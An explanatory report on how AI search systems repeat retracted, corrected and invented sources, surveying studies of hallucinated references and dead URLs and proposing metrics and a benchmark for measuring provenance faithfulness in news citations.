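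In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) found that 212 of 397 randomly chosen retracted papers (53 percent) were cited in works published at least a year after the retraction. One paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations, and the median was one.

An author can legitimately cite a retracted paper to discuss what went wrong, but few do. Hsiao and Schneider found that 94.6 percent of citations made after a paper was retracted did not mention the retraction.

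Wikipedia editors do better. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, studied 845 problematic citations of retracted papers. Editors had removed 55 percent, added a mention of the retraction to 12 percent, and left the other 33 percent uncorrected.

An AI search system can repeat a retracted finding without citing a retracted paper. If it takes the finding from a later review or a Wikipedia article, checking the cited page's status will not reveal the retraction.

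### What models remember

Tests without web search show how much of the problem lies in the model itself. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers and asked whether each had been retracted. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models classified between 82 and 88 percent of them as not retracted.

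The retractions may have been in the training data despite this result. The models often replied that the text they were given contained no sign of a retraction, so they may not have used their training data to answer. They wrongly described only about 0.1 percent of other papers as retracted, so their answers were not random guesses.

Some chatbots seem to label papers as retracted based on their author's reputation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references, including 50 retracted papers by the anaesthesiologist Joachim Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5 percent of papers by other people named Boldt.

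Users seldom ask about retraction. Retraction Watch describes a study in which Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had questioned, submitting each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the published concerns. The researchers deliberately did not ask about retraction, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, and the model rated most of the papers highly.

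Gracia examined training data directly and found about 12,200 retracted papers in the public collection peS2o. For 79 percent of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. A collection of EU laws still had the erroneous wording for 95.5 percent of the 2,082 official corrections that Gracia could test. The EU publishes corrections separately and leaves the original text unchanged, so a reader who checks an answer against the original will find the same error.

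Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about corrected EU laws, without giving them any documents. Most answers matched neither version of the text. Of the 127 answers that matched one version, 45 percent gave the erroneous one. This does not prove that the errors came from the collections Gracia examined, and a model trained on the legal collection was no more likely to give the erroneous wording rather than the corrected one than the model it was built from. An AI model also made almost all of the study's judgements, with little human checking.

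### AI tools that search the literature

Search could solve the problem by finding the retraction notice, but it has not done so reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, most of them medical. For each paper, they asked the tools to give an overview of its topic, list relevant articles and summarize the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

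| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included without a warning in overviews or lists (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools made for research did worst. The test covered only 15 papers, so the margins are wide. The 95 percent confidence interval for ChatGPT 5's success rate runs from about 30 to 75 percent. A tool may also have a low number in the last column because it did not find the papers, rather than because it recognised their retractions. Newer or paid versions may do better.

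Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked chatbots which study had reached each one, so the right answer was always a retracted paper. ChatGPT-4o drew on a retracted paper in 74 answers and left out the retraction in more than a third of those. Grok 3 did so in 69 answers and left out the retraction in more than half of those. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper but invented references in 82 answers. Yao, Gu and colleagues do not state in their methods section whether the chatbots could search the web, so the results may reflect memory, search or both.

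Tools may recognise famous retractions because so many pages discuss them. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay compared how tools handled a famous retraction and a quiet one. Ai2 Scholar QA described the famous retraction and the criticism behind it, but summarised the other paper without any warning. Only one tool, Undermind, mentioned the quiet retraction. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found a similar pattern among human authors, with highly cited papers losing more citations after retraction than little-cited ones.

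### Finding the cause

The same wrong answer can come from training data, an outdated index or an unmarked copy, and researchers need a different test for each:

- **Training data:** ask the question with search switched off. Thelwall's 2026 study and Gracia's questions did this.
- **Outdated index:** compare the text the system retrieved with the live page. An outdated index will still hold wording that the publisher has since changed.
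- **Unmarked copy:** check whether the live version of the cited page has a notice. If it has none, refreshing the index will not help.

Labenbacher and colleagues saw only the tools' answers, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell poor retrieval from an outdated database or faulty reasoning.

A system can also have a retraction notice and omit it from its summary. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a search for one retracted paper in Elicit, a research tool. Elicit's text view had the word "RETRACTED" throughout, and its PDF had a watermark on every page, but its summary did not mention the retraction. An unmarked copy is an unlikely explanation, although Elicit might have generated the summary before it received the marked version.

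### Attaching the correction to the copy

Scholarly publishing has better tools for passing on a withdrawal. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (Bakker, Boughton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reference managers Zotero, EndNote and Papers now include data from Retraction Watch's database. Licences can help too. In 2014, the US National Library of Medicine required companies that regularly updated their copies of its data to take reasonable steps to make retractions known within 30 days.

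Evidence that such data improves AI answers is still limited. The best evidence comes from a second experiment by Gracia, who showed the five models the erroneous and corrected versions of each legal passage and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53 percent of the time, and the four larger ones mostly picked whichever passage came second. When labels gave the dates and identified the correction, those four chose correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time, while the smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so 65 percent of the time.

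The test was easy because the label practically gave the answer. It still suggests that a system shown both job figures needs to see the agency's correction notice alongside the passage.

Poynter proposed putting a snippet of code in each reprint of a news agency story. The code would check a central server and display a notice if the agency had issued a correction. The Gazette's page would then show the notice even if no editor updated it. The notice would reach an AI search system only if its crawler returned to the page after the correction and ran the code.

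## How do errors made by AI enter the sources it later retrieves?

AI errors enter the sources that AI systems later retrieve when someone publishes a model's output and a search engine indexes the page. Researchers have documented each step of this loop but have not measured how often an error goes through the whole loop.

### How the loop works

Suppose that the answer about the car plant had also cited a government report called "Regional Employment Outlook", which does not exist. The error could then spread in four steps:

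1. The model invents the report by combining a plausible title with the name of a real ministry.
2. A blogger copies the answer, including the reference, into a post.
3. A crawler fetches the post, and the search engine adds it to its index.
4. Another user asks whether the government has studied the closure. The system retrieves the post and cites it as evidence that the report exists.

The second answer passes a test of whether the cited source supports it, because the post does mention the report. A distorted reference to a real report can spread in the same way.

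Wikipedia and the press can form a similar loop, known as circular reporting. In 2008, an American student added a made-up name for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to Wikipedia's article on the animal, saying it was also known as a Brazilian aardvark. Newspapers later used the name, and Wikipedia's article then cited one of them as its source, as The New Yorker reported in 2014.

That loop is easier to trace than the one in the car plant example because Wikipedia keeps a public, dated record of every edit, so anyone can see that the name was there before the newspapers printed it. The invented government report began in a private chat. Unless the blogger mentions the chat, the post looks like the first publication to refer to the report.

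### Web addresses that lead nowhere

The Tow Center's test had already turned up made-up addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how common they are. They took the answers of ten products to 100 research questions and requested every cited address. When a page did not load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead address as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it had none. The table shows five of the ten products:

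| Product | Addresses | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across all ten, the share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0 to 13.3 percent. Rao and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, but the rates could be too high because the method counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before anyone archived it.

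Stale and invented addresses may have different causes. Most of the dead addresses from OpenAI Deep Research had once worked, which suggests that it took them from an outdated index. For GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models with search, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy. These models may have written addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results, but the evidence is limited because each model cited only about 300 to 400 addresses.

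Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented addresses at a combined rate of 10.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the simpler search products. But the test included only two agents. Google's produced about nine tenths of their invented addresses, and OpenAI's had a lower rate than the simpler products did on average, so the result does not show that agents in general invent more.

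All ten products are now old. In a second test, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 2,177 questions from experts, and 8.2 percent of the 168,021 web addresses they gave were dead.

### Checking an address before citing it

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a tool that models can use to check their own citations. It requests each URL and, if the server returns a "not found" error, searches the Wayback Machine. The model can then replace the URL and check again. On 435 of the expert questions, the share of dead URLs fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

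The remaining error rate is probably somewhat higher. A breakdown of the addresses that GPT-5.1 proposed while using the tool still lists 1.8 percent as probably invented. The tool also could not classify 10 to 20 percent of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11 percent were dead. If that rate held for every model, another 1 to 2 percent of each model's addresses would be dead.

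A model also has to act on the tool's results. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) describes a design that prevents invented references instead of removing them later. A database gives each passage an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier. Ordinary software then checks that the identifier belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the full reference. In a test of 100 references, Tay found that research tools such as Elicit and Consensus almost never invented one.

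Neither method stops the loop once someone has published the error. The blogger's post about the government report has a working address and a valid place in the index, so both methods would accept it.

### Invented references in published papers

Scholarly papers provide the best data on how many invented references people publish, because researchers can search for the cited work. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by asking them for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science, and between 14 and 95 percent of the references were invalid, depending on the model. Authors do not normally request references in bulk, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

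The researchers then checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. Software flagged 2,530 citations that it could not match to a known title, and research assistants searched for each one by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, or about one citation in 3,000. Of these, 603 referred to works they could not find and 136 to real works with the wrong details.

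Of the papers, 1.07 percent contained at least one invalid citation. The rate averaged 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. AI may explain the rise, but it cannot explain all of the earlier cases. Before ChatGPT existed, a paper at a 2022 security conference cited "Heimdallr" as a paper from a 2021 conference, but that conference's proceedings contain no such paper.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They used the share of unmatched titles from before language models came into wide use as a baseline, and attributed the later increase to AI. By August 2025, this increase ranged from 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, to 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. For all of 2025, they estimated 146,932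 invented references in the four collections they studied.

This is an estimate of a total, and the method cannot identify which unmatched references a model invented. Papers with stronger signs of AI writing had more unmatched references, which supports the explanation. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a smaller study with manual checks, found the same trend. It confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. At the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

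Peer review removes few of the references that AI invents. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 researchers admitted to copying reference data without checking it, and 23 of 30 reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Tay reports that the preprint server arXiv has since announced one-year bans for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, including invented references.

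### When many papers cite the same missing work

An invented reference can spread the way misprints do, when authors copy it from one another. Tay examined a paper on education governance attributed to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. They never wrote it, but Google Scholar listed 43 citations to it.

The origin of the reference is uncertain. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which would suggest a human mistake. But Tay considers those papers poor enough that the dates may be wrong.

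It is also unclear how many of the 43 authors copied the reference. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises an argument that the reference is a predictable product of language models, which combine real authors, journals and keywords. Several authors could therefore have received it in separate chats.

That possibility makes shared errors weaker evidence of copying. If models always invented the same false answer, the factor of 400 in the example from Dong and colleagues would fall to about 4. Most invented answers are less predictable. Xu and colleagues repeated a request and found that invented references varied much more than real ones.

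Many papers can also copy an error from one shared source. The most repeated invalid citation in *GhostCite* appeared in 16 papers and gave the wrong title for AugMix, a real paper on image recognition. *GhostCite* reports that the "cite" button on the peer-review site OpenReview supplied a reference with the same wrong title, so all 16 papers may have taken the error from there.

When Google Scholar cannot match a reference to a document, it sometimes creates an entry labelled "[CITATION]" from the reference alone, and the entry collects citations like any other. These entries are useful for old books that are not online, but they can also make invented papers look real. Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so an AI search system may not retrieve the entry directly, but Tay points out that library catalogues and reference managers can copy it to other sites.

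These entries can also make counts of invented references too low. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. By that rule, the Williamson and Piattoeva paper could pass as real because so many authors had cited it.

Some AI-written papers do exist, so a search for their titles will find them. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports on papers posted under AI-generated author names to Zenodo, a repository that gives any upload a permanent identifier. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar indexed the papers without verifying them. Many were backdated, which could make a copy look older than its original.

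### From a published error to an AI answer

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson and Piattoeva paper. It replied that the paper existed and linked to a page from another journal that had cited it. This is the fourth step of the loop, but with a scholarly page instead of the blog post. A paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake after finding a social media post that exposed it, but its answers changed with the wording of the question.

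In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented and attributed to screens. One preprint stated that the entire paper was made up. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India later cited the preprints as genuine in the journal *Cureus*, which retracted their article after the hoax came to light.

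The short delay suggests that the chatbots found the condition through web search, since training a new model usually takes longer. False pages reached both AI answers and the scholarly literature in this case. But people made up the disease, and there is no evidence that the reference in the *Cureus* paper came from a chatbot.

Pages that repeat AI errors can reach AI search answers quickly. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, posted articles about a concept they had invented, and eight of ten AI search platforms cited them within seven days. No other pages discussed the concept, whereas false claims about a well-covered subject would compete with more pages.

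### AI-written pages among cited sources

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI search systems cite pages that a model probably wrote. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classed 3,056 of these, or 16 percent, as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT.

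The result depends on the accuracy of Pangram, which correctly classified 200 texts by people and 200 by recent models. Even with no errors on the 200 human texts, its false alarm rate could be about 1.5 percent, but that would explain less than a tenth of the flagged pages. The rate could be higher on other kinds of writing, because the human texts all predated 2022 and included only abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news.

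Pangram seems more likely to miss AI writing than to flag human writing by mistake. Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested it on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news, and it missed 31 percent. If it missed the same share of AI-written pages among the cited pages and flagged no human writing, about 23 percent of the cited pages would be AI-written. But the researchers could not confirm that a model had written all 105 articles. A second detector, GPTZero, disagreed with Pangram on 19 of them.

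AI search systems may cite AI writing only because the web contains so much of it. The audit did not compare the cited pages with ordinary search results, so it does not show that the systems select AI writing disproportionately.

"AI-generated" also describes a page's wording, not its accuracy or origin. If a reporter interviews workers at the car plant and has a model write up the notes, the article may be accurate and original, yet Pangram would probably flag it. The Gazette's reprint is a copy with the wrong figure, but a person wrote it. The flagged pages included some on PubMed Central and a United Nations site, and the researchers did not check whether the pages were accurate. The 16 percent therefore measures how much AI text these systems cite, and an unknown share of that text contains errors.

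### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. An AI model writes its articles, and many of them reportedly came directly from Wikipedia, according to Digi Bangla Tech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI’s Grokipedia in Responses* (2026). When The Guardian asked GPT-5.2, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, just over a dozen questions, the model cited Grokipedia nine times.

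Larger tests found a much lower rate. Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing software, found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, about 1.9 percent. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes this figure from The Verge, which also found citations of Grokipedia in Perplexity and in Google's and Microsoft's AI products. The Guardian asked too few questions to give a general rate, and Ahrefs' prompts may not match what people usually ask.

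When a chatbot cites a Grokipedia article that repeats Wikipedia, it cites a copy instead of the original. This chain is longer than the one from the agency to the Gazette, because Wikipedia itself summarises other publications. A reader may have to go from the chatbot to Grokipedia, then to Wikipedia and finally to a newspaper to find out who reported a fact.

Where Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, the model may have introduced errors that no earlier source contains. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* mentions one such claim, that pornography contributed to the AIDS crisis. If another chatbot repeats a claim that Grokipedia's model invented, the error has passed from one AI to another without a blogger or careless scholar republishing it, because the company that runs the model also publishes its output. Ahrefs counted citations, so its figure does not measure how many answers repeated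 an error.

### Why nobody knows how often the loop closes

Multiplying the rates from these studies would not show how often an AI error enters a source that AI later retrieves, because each rate concerns a different kind of error. Rao and colleagues counted web addresses in answers, Zhao and colleagues counted references in papers, and Liu and colleagues posted articles designed to attract citations. An invented reference can also survive peer review but appear in a paper that no AI search system retrieves.

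To count these errors completely, a researcher would have to connect three records: the answer in which a model made the error, the page that repeated it and the later answer that relied on the page. Companies hold the first record, and users rarely publish it. That record is missing in the Williamson and Piattoeva case, and although it is public in the bixonimania case, it shows that a human invented bixonimania.

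Errors might also return through training instead of retrieval. Zhao and colleagues warn that developers train models on the same open-access papers that now contain invented references, so later models could learn those references. Tay doubts that this happens often, because each false reference is such a tiny part of the training data. Models would more plausibly learn a reference that hundreds of papers repeat than one that appears once. Tay suggests testing whether models produce known false references that predate ChatGPT more often than chance would predict, but had found no study that did so.

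## How can provenance faithfulness be measured?

The standard measures of citation quality test whether a cited page supports a claim, so a reprint scores as well as the original. A few newer benchmarks test whether models can find the original source, but most cover scientific papers. For news, researchers have published most of the parts that a test of provenance faithfulness would need, such as copies with a known history, inserted errors and dated replacements. A test that combined these parts could measure errors that a support score misses.

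### What the standard measures test

Many current measures build on a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s passes if a typical reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the cited text. The reader interprets the statement at a particular time, because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" becomes true only at a certain date. Later automated versions report the share of sentences that pass:

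AIS score = sentences attributable to the cited text / sentences judged

The Gazette's reprint passes this test because "According to the Gazette, the closure will eliminate 4,000 jobs" accurately describes the page. The same sentence with the agency named instead of the Gazette was accurate until noon on Monday. The definition includes a time to establish what the statement means, but the test does not cover whether the cited page is still current. Rashkin and colleagues left source quality to other measures.

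Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated a similar test in a benchmark called ALCE. A system gets a question and a fixed collection of 100-word passages, and must write an answer that cites them. Software then checks each statement sᵢ against Cᵢ, the set of passages cited for it. Let φ(text, statement) be 1 if the text entails the statement and 0 if it does not. Citation recall is:

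Recall(sᵢ) = 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(Cᵢ, sᵢ) = 1; otherwise 0

Citation precision looks for superfluous citations. A citation c is irrelevant if it does not support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement without it:

φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1

A citation gets a precision of 1 if the statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. ALCE averages recall over statements and precision over citations. For the statement that the closure will eliminate 4,000 jobs, the scores would be:

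| Pages cited | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's first version | 1 | 1 |
| The Gazette's reprint | 1 | 1 |
| The Gazette's and two other uncorrected reprints | 1 | 1 |
| The Gazette's reprint and the agency's corrected page | 1 | 0.5 |
| The agency's corrected page | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row assumes that the software still finds support for 4,000 when it reads the two pages together. In that case, ALCE marks the agency's corrected page as the irrelevant citation. The three reprints keep full precision because Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise redundant citations, which human writers also use to strengthen important claims.

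When software adds citations after a model has answered from memory, ALCE can penalise them only if the cited passages support the statements poorly. On one set of questions, ChatGPT scored 73.6 percent for citation recall when it read five passages before answering, and 26.7 percent when it answered from memory and software then found a passage for each statement. Better matching software could raise the second score without making the citations any more faithful.

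Few alternatives have become standard. A survey by Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 metrics but found only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used. These were ALCE and G-Eval, the latter of which uses a language model to grade qualities such as fluency. A later survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), concludes that such benchmarks remain limited as tests of provenance because they mainly evaluate support.

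Some recent benchmarks also grade the sources. *SourceBench* (2026) scores the quality of web pages that AI systems cite for 100 queries. *NewsBench* (2026) sorts cited sources into six types, including "primary", "journalistic" and "commercial content". The company's statement about the plant would presumably count as primary, but the agency's page and the Gazette's reprint would both count as journalistic, so the score would not distinguish between them.

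### Finding the source paper

Provenance is easier to test for scientific papers because databases give each one an identifier. In CheckThat!, an annual competition in automated fact-checking, systems try to find the paper behind a social media post that mentions a study without linking to it. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) explains that human fact-checkers need the paper to see whether the post describes its findings accurately. The 2025 competition used 15,967 pairs of tweets and studies from a collection of Covid-19 research, according to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025).

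The 2026 competition had 8,172 test posts in English, German and French, and 10,000 candidate papers. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which retrieves 100 candidates, reorders them by similarity to the post, and has a language model choose which of the top ten best supports the claim.

The system scored 0.763 on a measure called mean reciprocal rank. A post earns 1 point if the right paper comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/5, with nothing for lower positions. The score does not mean that the system put the right paper first for 76 percent of posts. That would be true only if it ranked the paper first or missed it entirely. If every other post had the right paper in second place, the share in first place, p, would be lower:

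p + (1 − p) / 2 = 0.763, so p ≈ 0.53

The system therefore put the right paper first for between 53 and 76 percent of posts, averaged over the three languages.

Another kind of benchmark hides a citation in a published paper and asks a model to find the cited work. *CiteME* (2024) let models search 218 million papers, far more than earlier benchmarks. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, built a newer dataset called CiteAlign from the proceedings of five computer science conferences. The model sees the passage, searches the Semantic Scholar database, and must choose a paper within five actions. The test set has 299 passages from 2025:

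| System | Correct paper found |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7% |
| AttriCite (4 billion parameters) | 59.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.4% |
| First result of a simple search | 35.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% |

AttriCite is Qwen3-4B trained with rewards for choosing the right paper. Claude Haiku's result is weak evidence of how well it recognises sources, because 154 of its 299 attempts ended in an error and the researchers ran it only once. The test also leaves out some of the hardest cases, because Choi and colleagues kept a passage only if at least one search based on its text had returned the right paper.

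The benchmark treats the author's own citation as the correct answer, but the cited paper may not be where the finding originated. If an author cites a review for a trial's result, a model that names the trial gets no credit. A different paper may also be an equally good citation. *CiteGuard* (2025), which supplied the search environment for CiteAlign, describes several suitable alternatives that its system found.

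Scoring the origin would require another step. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes tracing citations back to the earliest relevant source and recording its date. It presents this as a research direction and gives no scores.

### Recognising a replaced document

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether language models notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. The test used 48 replacements among the technical standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose index lists which standard replaced which, so the researchers did not have to label anything themselves.

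For each replacement, they wrote a question and an answer that wrongly cited the old standard. They also wrote three correct answers for comparison. The first cited the new standard, the second cited the old one but concerned a date before its replacement, and the third cited an older standard that a newer one had updated without replacing. A model that rejects every answer citing an old document would catch the error but also reject the last two correct answers.

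The models caught nearly every error when they had a correct record of replacements. Shah and colleagues then removed half of the links from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. Each model judged those 24 cases with and without the faulty record:

| Model | Errors caught from the two texts alone | Errors caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
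| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When warned that the record was incomplete, the three larger models again caught most of the errors they had begun to miss, but the warning also brought back false alarms about standards that were still in force. An evaluator who gives a model judge an incomplete list of corrections may therefore get worse results than one who provides only the texts.

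### A proposed test for news

The evaluation proposed below combines these designs with published methods for studying copies. It needs a collection of articles whose history is known because its designers made the copies.

**Lineage.** The designers start with original reports and make four kinds of copy that Metales and colleagues used: verbatim reprints, shortened reprints, rewrites, and rewrites with invented details. For each copy, they record its parent, its time of publication and any changes. They also need independent reports of the same events, which two writers could produce from notes from different interviews, without seeing each other's articles. The designers could check whether the artificial copy chains are realistic by comparing them with real ones from *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles that keeps duplicates.

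*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) gives a method for inserting errors into real documents. A language model finds the smallest change that makes a document state a plausible wrong answer of the same kind as the correct one, such as 4,000 instead of 400. Some errors should be inserted into the original before anyone copies it, so that the copies contain them too. Others should be inserted into a single copy to show which later texts were copied from it, just as a repeated misprint in a reference shows that the reference was copied.

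**Corrections.** The designers then correct some originals and update only some of the copies. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) keeps only questions that a model answers correctly from the corrected text and incorrectly from the old one. Otherwise, a model could answer correctly without using the correction. Controls like those of Shah and colleagues would also help. For example, the answer to a question about what the agency first reported on Monday morning is still 4,000, and a follow-up story about retraining for the workers doesn't withdraw anything.

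The collection needs both invented and real facts. Invented events are best for testing how a system handles copies and corrections, because the answers cannot be in the model's training data. Testing whether a model answers from memory requires real facts, such as the year a well-known factory opened.

Evaluators should record more than the final links. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) suggests noting which page supplied a claim, which source the answer credited, whether the system retrieved that source, and how many steps separated the page from the source. The paper examined citations to sources that an AI system had not retrieved. A retrieved intermediary had supplied the whole claim in 16 cases and part of it in four. One answer credited a book for a claim about courage that came from a retrieved summary, and the note on the book contained nothing to support the claim.

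### Four measures

Each measure is a simple proportion:

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Original citation rate | Supported citations that link to the original | All supported citations |
| Page reliance rate | Claims that follow an edited passage | All claims tested with an edit |
| False corroboration rate | Statements of "several sources" that rest on one copy chain | All statements of "several sources" |
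| Correction rate | Answers that use the correction | All answers to questions about corrected facts |

**Original citation rate.** A low rate can mean that the system did not find the original, or that it found the original and cited a copy. Choi and colleagues separate the two causes for scientific papers, and the same formula works here:

original citation rate = share of claims for which the system retrieved the original × share of those for which it cited the original

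The **page reliance rate** uses the substitution method of Abbas and colleagues. A variation that gives each reprint a different figure could also identify which copy the system used. If six reprints give figures from 4,100 to 4,600, for example, an answer of 4,300 points to a single reprint. However, the disagreement among the reprints may itself change how the model answers.

**False corroboration rate.** A reporter may add some checking to an agency story, so a yes-or-no label for whether reports share a source can be too strict. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* calculates how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth at four levels of dependence. From the lowest level to the highest, the three together count as 3, 1.7, 1.3 and 1 independent reports. An evaluation could use such weights where its designers know how much each reporter checked.

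**Correction rate.** A useful measure distinguishes failing to find a correction from finding it and not using it. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026) tested a method that rewrites a correction until searches can find it. The share of answers that reflected the correction rose from 52.2 to 73.4 percent, while the share of questions for which the search missed it fell from 40 to 13 percent. If answers could reflect the correction only when it was retrieved, the system used it in about 87 percent of the cases where it was retrieved before the change (52.2 / 60) and 84 percent after it (73.4 / 87). The improvement came from retrieval, with no sign that the model got better at using what it retrieved.

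### An invented case

Suppose an AI search system makes 100 claims about stories in the collection, each with one citation. The cited pages support 90 of the claims, and 60 of those 90 citations link to the original. When the evaluators edit the passages and ask again, 9 of the 90 claims keep the old value. In 40 answers, the system says that several sources agree, but in 25 of those answers all the cited pages belong to one chain. Of 50 answers about corrected facts, 30 use the correction.

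| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Original citation rate | 60 / 90 | 67% |
| Page reliance rate | 81 / 90 | 90% |
| False corroboration rate | 25 / 40 | 62.5% |
| Correction rate | 30 / 50 | 60% |

Measuring only support would give a score of 90 percent. A system that always linked to the original, never answered from memory and used every correction could get the same score. The 20 answers that miss a correction may not lower the score, because an uncorrected reprint supports the old figure.

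The measures can also be combined. Any number of the 9 claims that keep the old value could be among the 60 with a link to the original, so between 51 and 60 of the 100 claims have a citation that supports them, leads to the original and appears to have influenced the answer.

The log of retrieved pages would help explain the 30 links to copies. If the system had retrieved the original for 75 of the 90 supported claims, it would have failed to find it 15 times and passed over it another 15 times:

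75 / 90 × 60 / 75 = 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.67

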